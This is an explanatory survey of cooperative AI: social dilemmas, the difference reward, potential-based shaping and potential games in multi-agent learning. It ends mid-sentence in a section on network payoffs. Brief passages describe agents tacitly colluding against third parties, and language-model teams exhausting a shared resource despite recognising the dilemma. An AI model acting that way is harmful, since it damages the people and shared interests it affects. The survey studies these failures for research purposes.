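# Cooperative AI: getting autonomous agents to cooperate without communication or central control

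## What cooperative AI is for, and what "without communication" means

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how agents, whether people, organisations or machines, can come to work together when all of them could benefit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a field in its own right. The paper defines a cooperation problem as one in which agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily bring this about. In one of its examples, a car needs to cross several busy lanes, and a second car would make room, but only if the first keeps moving and does not settle in front of it. Both would gain from the manoeuvre, but it may well fail.

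People get past such problems by talking, signing contracts or obeying a traffic officer. In a harder version of the problem, the agents can't exchange messages or make contracts, and no controller directs them. A designer who wants them to cooperate then has to work mainly through the rewards each agent pursues.

Sometimes distance prevents agents from communicating quickly enough. Dafoe and colleagues note that messages between NASA's headquarters and the Perseverance rover on Mars take between three and 23 minutes, so the rover has to do much of its own steering. In other cases, agents could communicate but would have no reason to believe one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) concede that language models will reduce the number of situations in which an inability to communicate causes problems. They expect the remaining ones to involve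 split-second decisions, costly channels, complexity or privacy.

### Rewards, equilibria and three small games

The field takes most of its vocabulary from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. An agent is a program or robot that observes, acts and receives such a score, called its reward, which its builders made or trained it to maximise over time. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. A reward structure is the rule that assigns rewards to all the agents based on what they do together. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' original rewards, before anyone redesigns them. If redesigned rewards counted, a designer could "improve" welfare by adding ten to everyone's score.

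A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The result need not be good, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the agent that chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent that chooses the column.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
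| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get a total of 2, when they could have had 6 by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect. The price of anarchy measures the loss as the ratio of the best total payoff to the total payoff in the worst equilibrium, which here is 6 to 2, or 3.

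In the stag hunt, an agent has no temptation to abandon a partner who hunts stag, but it may worry that its partner will hunt hare instead. Two agents that hunt stag together get 4 each. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever its partner does, and one that hunts stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If an agent expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag earns it 4p on average and hunting hare earns it a certain 3, so stag pays more on average only if p exceeds 3/4. Two agents that each put this probability at 70 percent will both hunt hare, even though each would earn more from hunting stag if the other did too.

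*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt with one definition. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The stag hunt has only fear, so it is a social dilemma under this definition, though not under the stricter one above.

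A pure coordination problem has neither motive. For example, two robots each carry half of a load to one of two doors, and both must choose the same door.

| Two doors | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are several good joint plans here, and the robots fail only if they pick different ones. If each tosses a coin, they fail half the time. They need a convention, which is an arbitrary but shared way of choosing among equally good plans, such as "always left". Changing the rewards can do little in this game, because the robots already have the same goal, and no change that treats the two doors alike will determine which one they should take. This is a small example of the formal limits on cooperation without communication.

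The idea of a potential game connects the three tables. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its action, the change in its reward equals the change in a single function common to all the agents. Agents that improve their own rewards one at a time therefore all increase the same function. For the two doors, that function is the common reward. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. Let the function be 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. Each increase then equals the gain of the agent that switches to defection (5 − 3, then 1 − 0), and the function is highest at mutual defection. A common function makes the agents' progress orderly, but whether they reach a good outcome depends on how the function is designed.

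### Four capabilities, and what silence removes

Dafoe and colleagues name four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The three tables show how unevenly each helps.

Understanding means that an agent's behaviour adequately accounts for the consequences of its actions, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind others' actions. A policy fitted to its surroundings by trial and error counts, even without deliberate reasoning. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate a lack of understanding with two researchers choosing what to work on. One is happy with either of two problems as long as they work together, while the other cares about only one of them. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, the two may end up on different problems, leaving both worse off.

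How much communication helps depends on the game. With two doors, saying "left" is enough, because the speaker has no reason to lie and the listener has no reason to deviate. Announcing "stag" also works in the stag hunt, because a partner who believes it does best by hunting stag, which makes it best for the speaker to do the same. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing. Both agents already know everything about the game, and each still does better by defecting, whatever the other has promised. Being unable to communicate therefore hurts agents most when their interests agree, and formally makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of failed cooperation.

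Commitment would help in the prisoner's dilemma. If one agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Institutions, the last of the four, are sets of rules that structure behaviour. They range from conventions to norms that a group enforces with informal sanctions to formal law, and they include interventions that change the payoffs.

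Removing communication and institutions leaves understanding intact but also removes most forms of commitment. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, reputation systems, contracts, trusted hardware and delegation to a central planner all depend on some social infrastructure. An agent by itself can still do something hard to reverse, but this influences the others only if they can see it. Repeated interaction can also still support cooperation. The strategy tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, requires only that an agent observe and remember that move.

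Without communication or central control, agents must rely almost entirely on understanding one another. In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues write that understanding one another's strategies well enough is all agents need to identify and sustain a feasible cooperative equilibrium, but that getting this understanding from behaviour alone is "generally implausible". The space of strategies is too large to search, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and an agent may have an incentive to misrepresent its own.

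A designer can also change the agents' payoffs, which the agenda counts as an institution. Rewriting the rewards before the agents start changes the rules of their game, even if nobody intervenes afterwards, so "without institutions" can only mean that no institution is at work while the agents act. Reward design also fits a little awkwardly within the field, because Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given, and a new reward changes what an agent pursues. This is a further reason to keep measuring welfare in the original rewards.

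### Shared goals and separate ones

How much the agents' interests overlap decides which of these problems a designer faces. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish pure common interest, where any gain for one is a gain for all, from pure conflict and from the broad middle of mixed motives. Pure conflict is rare. If one looks only at how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet machine-learning researchers had given a good deal of attention to the exception, in games such as chess, go and poker. Of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10 to 15 percent went to studies of conflict, against 2 percent in economics. (The authors sorted papers by keyword, so these are rough figures.)

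The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, prioritizes work on mixed motives. According to its *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and work on fully cooperative settings is significantly less likely to score highly on impact. The Foundation also prefers work with a clear path to benefit on a very large scale, for instance tools for collective decisions in vast populations, or ways to avoid severe conflict involving military AI. Its example of a narrower application is coordination between autonomous vehicles, although self-driving cars were the opening illustration of the 2020 agenda. These preferences reflect where the Foundation thinks its money does most good, and they don't imply that coordinating vehicles is easy.

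Roboticists mostly start from shared goals, because one owner usually deploys all their machines. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect common interest to arise chiefly where a single principal (the person or organisation that agents act for) deploys several agents to do one job. The principal may use several agents because parts of the job must happen at the same time in different places, because the problem would be intractable for a single agent in charge of everything, or because the others can carry on when one breaks down.

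The obvious reward for such a group is a team reward, which is the same for all agents and measures the group's result. It removes every motive for rivalry, but an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions affected the score, a problem called credit assignment. A difference reward addresses this by giving each agent the group's result minus what that result would have been without the agent's action. If the agents begin with separate goals, a designer can instead mix their rewards. The prosocial weight w is the share of an agent's redesigned reward that comes from another agent's reward. At w = 0, the agent is rewarded only for its own score.

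Hammond and colleagues use the same distinction to sort the failures of multi-agent systems. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to align their actions. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Both a war and an emptied fishery count. Collusion is cooperation where people want the agents to compete, such as in a market. It is tacit when competitors cooperate at the expense of third parties without any agreement.

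They demonstrate miscoordination with a driving experiment in which two versions of GPT-3.5 had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been fine-tuned to follow American rules and yield to the right, the other to follow Indian conventions and yield to the left. These models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. As in the two-door problem, each rule works well among agents that share it. The models are old and the experimenters set up the conflict deliberately, so the figure does not estimate how often such conflicts will happen on real roads.

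According to *Institutional AI* (2026), standards, shared conventions and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion result from what the agents maximise and can return despite safety training when they benefit the agents. Hammond and colleagues are more cautious, but they also expect miscoordination to decline as agents become more capable, and warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Conflict seems the natural target for a designer who can change only rewards.

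Funders have meanwhile turned to agents with many different owners. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, opened a joint call for research worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four themes:

- realistic sandboxes and testbeds;
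- the science of agent networks, which asks how collective behaviour emerges and fails;
- stress tests of the infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment;
- oversight and control of agent populations already in use.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the sponsors expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

Most of this agenda aims to give agents better channels and institutions, but a small part concerns cooperation without them. In its detailed programme, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences asks for agents that foster cooperation where central mechanisms are "undesirable or infeasible". It excludes solutions that rely on one privileged principal who governs all the agents, and toy matrix games with no credible route to realistic agents. Both exclusions matter for reward design, because a designer who writes every agent's reward is close to being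 such a principal, and much of the theory starts from matrix games like the three above.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Real agents move about, see only part of their surroundings, and affect what will be possible later. They rarely face a simple choice between cooperating and defecting. The standard model for this is the Markov game, in which the agents' joint actions change a shared state and yield rewards over many steps. Each agent maximises a discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now.

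Cooperation then becomes a property of whole policies. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperating and defecting policies whose long-run rewards satisfy the inequalities for R, P, T and S. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Firing earns no reward. The agents used independent learning, in which each learns from its own data and treats the other as part of the environment. They fired more when apples were scarce. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, and both receive a reward if they are close together when the prey is caught. Both games reduced to a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters tabulated the long-run rewards, but some changes that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other. A correct payoff table can therefore still omit information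 that a designer needs.

Two later games have become common test cases. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both for groups of five agents, with each agent getting a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a separate aquifer, which some accounts call a river. Waste builds up in the aquifer and slows the growth of apples, and beyond a certain level none grow. Each episode begins just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns no reward, while those who stay eat the apples it makes possible. Contributing takes time and travel, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) contrasts with laboratory games in which players contribute through a single decision.

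In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode's 1,000 steps. In the version in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the map is 24 by 26 squares, regrowth depends on other apples within a radius of 3, and an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another. Cleanup is thus a public-goods problem, in which agents must give up reward to provide something everyone shares, while Harvest is a commons problem, in which they must avoid using up a shared resource.

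To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues stopped some agents in Harvest from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. They then compared the average rewards of cooperators and defectors for each number of cooperators. Agents earned more when everyone cooperated than when everyone defected, but a single agent could earn more by defecting. Ordinary learning agents with unaltered rewards failed to reach a good collective outcome in either game.

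However, agents can also score highly in Harvest by excluding rivals rather than by restraining themselves. Some versions give agents a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work on this version, in which agents first explore, then overharvest until returns collapse, and finally learn to use the beam, which preserves the apples by reducing how many agents pick at once.

 

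### Four things that may be missing

"Without communication" can describe quite different situations, because a group of agents may lack any of four things and lean heavily on the others.

The agents may not exchange messages at run time. This rules out explicit communication, which means sending messages over a channel intended to inform other agents. Information can still pass between them through the environment. For example, an agent in Cleanup that finds clean water can infer that another agent has been cleaning it. Coordination through such traces in a shared environment is called stigmergy.

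If there is no controller at run time, each agent acts only on its own observations. Engineers call this decentralised execution. It still allows a great deal of central planning beforehand.

The agents may also lack joint training. In centralised training, one process sees all the agents' data, even if the agents later act alone. Dafoe and colleagues compare coordination that comes from long practice to a sports team whose players move like a single organism. Such a team can play in silence because it has already settled what to do. Two robots that play many rounds of the two-door game together may well agree on left. If one of them is then paired with a robot from another laboratory that learned right, they will fail every time, which is worse than tossing coins. Agents with different owners often have no shared training, and researchers call their task zero-shot coordination.

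Finally, agents may be unable to see one another's actions or, as a separate restriction, one another's rewards. Tit-for-tat needs only the other agent's actions. Hughes and colleagues propose a penalty for unequal rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, which requires each agent to observe, at every step, a smoothed record of what every other agent has earned. No agent sends a message, but something has to measure those rewards and deliver them. A company could engineer this within its own fleet, but competitors would need an agreement to disclose their agents' rewards.

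| Agents | Messages | Run-time controller | Joint training | Others' actions | Others' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | None | None | Same game, separate learning | Visible when in view | Hidden |
| Hughes and colleagues, with the inequality penalty | None | None | Same games, separate learning | Visible when in view | Visible, smoothed |
| Language models in *OpenSocialJax* | None | None | None in the game | Visible when in view | Hidden |

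The last row refers to *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which placed eight language models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Most teams consisted of five copies of one model, which gives the agents a common background even without joint training. The models often discovered enough of the rules to raise their scores. But fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest variant. The test is small, with three sampled configurations per model and game, and the hidden rules make it harder than the original games. But the strongest model's teams ran out of apples even though the model described the dilemma explicitly in its notes.

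## Rewarding each agent for its contribution to a shared goal

Credit assignment under a team reward gets harder as the group grows. Suppose a hundred agents share one score, and each can either add 1 to it or do nothing. If 99 of them choose at random with equal probability, their combined contribution varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 5, while the remaining agent can change the score by only 1. That agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the expected gap between the two average scores was twice its standard error. In practice the other agents are learning too, so the averages go out of date while the agent collects them.

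*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists credit assignment as one of the four main challenges of learning in groups. It can cause trouble in small teams too. *Megaverse* (2021) tested teams of two and four simulated agents on eight tasks, gradually making each agent's reward depend on its teammates' rewards. Sharing rewards this way had no effect or did harm on every task except tower building, though there were only three runs per setting. A team reward can also discourage a slower learner from experimenting, because its experiments get in the way of a teammate that is already competent and lower the score for both.

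### The difference reward

At NASA's Ames Research Center, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues studied this problem under the name "collective intelligence". They started from a function G that scores what all the agents do together, and asked which private reward each agent should maximise so that G ends up high. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, propose what later work calls the difference reward:

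D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z stands for the actions of all the agents, and the subtracted term is the counterfactual. To make "without i" precise, they replaced agent i's action with a fixed one, c_i, which can stand for doing nothing. They called the reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

Suppose two rovers can each visit one of two sites, worth 10 and 4. A second visit to the same site adds nothing. The table compares the difference reward with a rule that splits each site's value equally among its visitors.

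| Where the rovers go | Group's result | Equal split | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the first site | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| One to each site | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| Both to the second site | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Under the equal split, both rovers stay at the first site, because each gets 5 there and would get only 4 at the other. The group earns 10. Under the difference reward, a rover at the crowded site gets nothing, because the group would still earn 10 without it. If it moves to the other site, the group earns 14 and the rover gets 4, the amount the group would lose without it. One rover moves, and then neither has a reason to switch sites.

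Unlike equal shares, difference rewards don't always add up to the group's result. When both rovers are at the first site, the group earns 10, but their difference rewards sum to zero. This doesn't matter if the reward is only a number in a training program, but it would if someone had to pay the rovers out of what the group earned.

In this example, the difference reward gives both rovers the same incentive to move, but if both move at once, the group earns only 4. The reward doesn't determine which rover should move, so they need another way to decide, such as learning at different moments or following a convention.

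### Alignment and sensitivity

Wolpert and Tumer judge a private reward by two criteria. The reward should be aligned with the group's goal, a property they call factoredness. For any two joint actions that differ only in what agent i does, the agent's reward must be higher exactly when G is higher. The difference reward passes this test by construction. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i actually does, so it cancels when one compares the two cases:

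D_i(z) − D_i(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

This is the condition for a potential game with G as the common function, so the joint action with the highest G is always an equilibrium.

Applying this to the prisoner's dilemma, with G as the sum of the two payoffs, removes the dilemma. If one agent switches from mutual defection to cooperation, the total rises from 2 to 5, and if the other follows, it rises to 6. The approach can still fail in the stag hunt. When both agents hunt hare, one that switches to stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3, so both stay with hare even though hunting stag together would give 8. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that an aligned system can't have a tragedy of the commons. That is right insofar as no agent can gain at the group's expense, but agents can still get stuck. As Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, no agent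 at an equilibrium can raise G by changing its action alone, but several agents might raise it by changing theirs together.

The other criterion, which they call learnability, is how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. The team reward is perfectly aligned, but its learnability falls as the group grows. In the example with a hundred helpers, the difference reward is 1 if the agent helps and 0 if it doesn't, because the other 99 contributions cancel. They rarely cancel so completely. A rover's reward for visiting a site still depends on whether another rover is there, and Tumer and Wolpert note that a reward generally can't be both aligned and entirely free of other agents' influence.

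Designers can check both properties before training. Agogino and Tumer (2008) did this for simulated rovers in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*. In the harder of two settings, they selected good rewards about a hundred times faster than by running full simulations.

The choice of c_i doesn't affect alignment, but it does affect sensitivity. Instead of subtracting the result of a fixed action, one can subtract the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken. If the other rover is at the first site, G is 10 when our rover joins it and 14 when it goes elsewhere. The average is 12, so the rewards are −2 and +2, and the gap is still 4. Tumer and Wolpert tried this version on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The goal is for the errors of the chosen devices to cancel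 out. With 100 agents, the averaged version did best, and agents given the team reward did poorly. At 1,000 agents, the averaged version's error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search by trial and error. The version with a fixed action didn't benefit from the extra devices in the same way.

### A crowded bar and a team of rovers

A clear early test uses the El Farol bar problem, in which agents want to visit a bar but not when it is crowded. In Wolpert and colleagues' version, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors. Six visitors on each night would account for only 42 agents, a quarter of the total. Each agent keeps a running estimate of each night's reward, based only on its own past rewards, and favours the nights with the highest estimates.

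After 2,000 weeks, agents that split each night's value equally had spread themselves evenly across the week, and the group earned an average of 3.25. The average was 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with the difference reward, close to the maximum of about 13.2. Agents given the team reward eventually reached a similar level, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference reward.

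The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. If one of the 132 moved to a quiet night, attendance there would rise to seven and the group's total would fall by about 0.03, so the difference reward gives it no reason to move. Under the equal split, the same move would raise its reward from almost nothing to 0.31, so agents keep moving until every night is overcrowded. A high total can still mean a wasted evening for most of the group, which is harmless if the agents are software processes but less so if they act for people.

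Agogino and Tumer's *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* applies the idea to a task closer to robotics. Simulated rovers move around a two-dimensional plane for 15 steps and observe scattered sites. Only the closest observation of each site counts toward the team's score, contributing the site's value divided by the rover's squared distance from it. A small neural network steers each rover using sensor readings of nearby sites and other rovers, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the networks that score well.

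They compared the team reward, the difference reward and a selfish reward that scored each rover as if it were alone. With ten rovers, those given the selfish reward improved quickly at first, since a rover soon learns to drive towards a site. They then stopped improving, and rovers with the team reward slowly overtook them. The difference reward did best by a wide margin. It also did best with 30 rovers and sites that moved before every episode, where selfish rovers tended to crowd around valuable sites that others were already observing. The difference reward's largest advantage over the team reward was 600 percent.

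Researchers still use this task, often in a harder form. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026), the rovers share one reward and can't communicate, and a site counts only if enough of them stay there together for long enough. This rule exposes a weakness of the difference reward. Suppose a site worth 10 needs two rovers. The first to arrive gets nothing, because the group scores zero with or without it, so it has no reason to wait for a partner. Once both are there, each gets the full 10, so the rovers face the same problem as the players in a stag hunt. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) applies counterfactual rewards to exploration and tests them on similar rover tasks, in which the team reward arrives only at the end of an episode.

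### Who computes the counterfactual

To reward an agent for its contribution, someone has to work out what the group would have achieved without it. This is easy in the bar problem, where an agent needs only the attendance on the night it went, whereas the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights. A rover needs to know which rover is closest to each site it can see, and that rover's distance from the site. In most systems, the calculation requires the formula for G and a record of what every agent did. If G is social welfare, someone also has to collect all the agents' rewards and add them up.

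The calculation edits the record without running the episode again. Wolpert and colleagues regard this as a crucial strength because it requires no model of how the world works. But the editing has to cover everything the agent affected. In Cleanup, deleting only an agent's own movements would leave in the record the apples that grew because it cleaned the water, so its cleaning would earn no credit. A designer would also have to work out which apples to delete. In the bar problem, agents affect one another so little that deleting each agent's own choices is a good approximation.

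Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, tried to do without the global record. After each step, a central process broadcasts the value of G. Each agent uses these values to learn to estimate G from only its local situation and action. It then subtracts its estimate for a default action from the G it just received. Agents don't need to know the formula for G or what the others did.

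In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this approximation ended up nearly as good as the exact difference reward and almost ten times better than the team reward, though it took much longer to learn than the exact version. The size of the gain is a little surprising, because in this task the subtracted term is just a running average and can't follow what the other 999 agents do in a particular week. The rover results were more modest:

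| Team | Compared with the exact difference reward | Compared with the team reward | Tested cases in which the estimate was aligned with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rovers | 88% | 23% better | 94% |
| 100 rovers | 79% | 49% better | 78% |

The approximation gives up the guarantee of alignment, and the last column suggests that this does more harm in larger teams. Colby and colleagues also put policies trained in simulation on five real robots, which had to find ten people standing in a room. The robots observed nine of them, and then all ten after the people had moved. Each robot chose its own route, but the robots' laser scanners couldn't reliably detect other robots, so each robot reported its position to a central hub, which sent back where the others were.

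When training takes place in one location, a learned model can supply the counterfactual. A well-known method, Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients or COMA, trains a "critic" that sees every agent's data and predicts the long-run team reward Q for any joint action. To judge an action, it subtracts what the critic predicts on average if this agent had acted differently and the others had done the same:

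A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) · Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

Here s is the state, a is the joint action, and π_i(b) is the probability that agent i's policy chooses action b. The subtracted part is a counterfactual baseline, much like Tumer and Wolpert's average over an agent's own moves. It doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, so subtracting it makes the policy updates less noisy without changing their average direction. After training, the designer can discard the critic and let the agents act on their own observations.

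The critic is hard to train because it must predict all future rewards for joint actions that may never have occurred. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by applying the subtraction to the immediate reward, which is a simpler function. If the reward formula is unknown, their method, Dr.Reinforce, trains a network to predict the reward. In the longer version of the paper (2020), they tested teams of rovers of increasing size on a 10-by-10 grid. With the exact formula, the rovers always learned good policies, even in large teams where other methods of this family seemed to fail. The learned network was less reliable because, like COMA's critic, it could memorise the rewards seen in training and mispredict the rest.

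All these methods suit an owner who trains a whole fleet together. Competing owners would have to agree on G and share their agents' data to compute it.

### Credit in teams of language models

Some recent work with language models does not try to measure each agent's contribution. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of four copies of a small language model under a single team reward. Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and each team's reward is compared with the average of the eight. Training then makes everything a team's members wrote more likely if the team did better than average, and less likely if it did worse. An idle member of a successful team therefore gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. But over many problems, the credit and blame for behaviour that occurs equally often in good and bad teams should cancel out.

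This is workable partly because all four agents run the same model, so training only has to identify which behaviour helps, regardless of which copy displayed it. It also requires eight attempts per problem. Jha and colleagues found that rewarding each agent for its own success created a social dilemma and undermined cooperation. However, their agents could send messages, and one of the two tasks required them to combine private information, so the result is weak evidence about teams that can't communicate.

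Rewarding agents that don't communicate is harder when they work at different times. If one robot explores an area and another uses the findings hours later, the shared reward arrives long after the exploration and depends on how well the second robot did its part. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards unchanged and adds two training signals. One steers early agents towards information likely to be useful later, and the other teaches late agents how to use what they find. In all 60 comparisons, the same learning methods had higher mean task completion with these signals than without them, by an average of 14.1 percent. The agents need no extra communication at run time, but the designer has to build a lot of knowledge about the task into training, including how informative each observation is likely to be.

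### Shaping rewards without changing the game

Qiao and colleagues use knowledge of the task to speed up learning. A more common way to do this is reward shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress. But a rover that gets a bonus of 5 whenever it approaches a site may learn to drive back and forth collecting bonuses.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer writes a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each state is. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the agent gets an extra reward of

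F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor the agent applies to its other rewards. (This potential is a different thing from the common function of a potential game.) Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 near the site and 0 elsewhere. Approaching the site earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Driving away again earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which one step later counts for −4.5. The round trip brings nothing.

The same cancellation happens on every path. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

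[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends, or that the episode runs forever and Φ stays bounded. The sum depends only on the starting state, so shaping lowers or raises the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a single agent's best policy therefore stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to groups. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping doesn't change which policy is an agent's best response. A Nash equilibrium consists of best responses, so the set of equilibria also stays the same, however many agents receive shaped rewards.

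This guarantee means that potential-based shaping can't remove a prisoner's dilemma. In the one-shot game, it shifts all of an agent's payoffs by the same number, so defecting still gives a higher payoff. The same problem arises when the game is repeated. A designer could give a high potential to the state in which both agents have just cooperated, but the agents would lose the bonus when they left that state, or gradually while they remained in it. Removing the dilemma requires changing the agents' underlying goals, as the difference reward does.

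Shaping can nevertheless influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that an agent with shaped rewards learns exactly as it would without them if its initial estimate of each state's value were raised by that state's potential, Φ. These higher estimates guide what the agent tries early on, and later experience can correct them. In a stag hunt on a map, the designer could assign a higher potential to places near the stag. Both hunters would then spend more time there and meet more often. Once each finds the other there more than three-quarters of the time, hunting stag yields a higher average reward than hunting hare, and both learn to hunt stag. Shaping can also help in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which have several equilibria, some of them cooperative. However, a misleading potential could also steer the agents to a worse equilibrium.

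This method needs less infrastructure than the difference reward. An agent can compute its own shaping reward from the states it passes through, without knowing the formula for G or what the others did. But it needs a good potential, which a person usually has to supply. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used hand-written schemes for simulated robot football, for instance to make players keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, derived potentials from the kind of symbolic plans older AI systems use.

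Another approach uses ordinary shaping rewards and adjusts their weights according to how well the agents perform. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents to play simulated football in teams of two. Weaker agents inherited the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, with small random changes. The agents began by chasing the ball for individual rewards, and over time the weights shifted towards winning the match. This approach offers no guarantees about equilibria, and someone has to run the tournament that determines which agents copy which.

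*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines shaping and difference rewards in two ways. The first uses the counterfactual as the potential. This keeps the original equilibria, and the designer doesn't have to write a potential. The second adds potential-based shaping to the difference reward, so that each agent gets D_i + F. The difference reward keeps the agent aligned with the group's goal, while the potential guides its early attempts. With this second version, Devlin and colleagues report learning up to 23.8 times faster, or joint policies up to 196 percent better, than with difference rewards alone. These best results relied on prior knowledge of the task that was good enough to put into a potential.

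## Setting local payoffs in networks so that selfish choices add up

Most of the methods above rely on a training phase, when someone can collect records and compute rewards from them. Many engineered systems must adjust while running, and each part can measure only what happens nearby. Engineers of road, sensor and wireless networks often treat the parts as players in a game. They give each part a payoff (its reward for one joint choice) that it can compute from local measurements, and let it pursue that payoff selfishly. The hard part is choosing payoffs that lead the whole system to a good state.

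### Why improvement one agent at a time must stop

The usual starting point is the potential game, with its single common function, here called φ. Write a_i for agent i's action, a_−i for everyone else's actions and U_i for agent i's payoff. The exact condition is that

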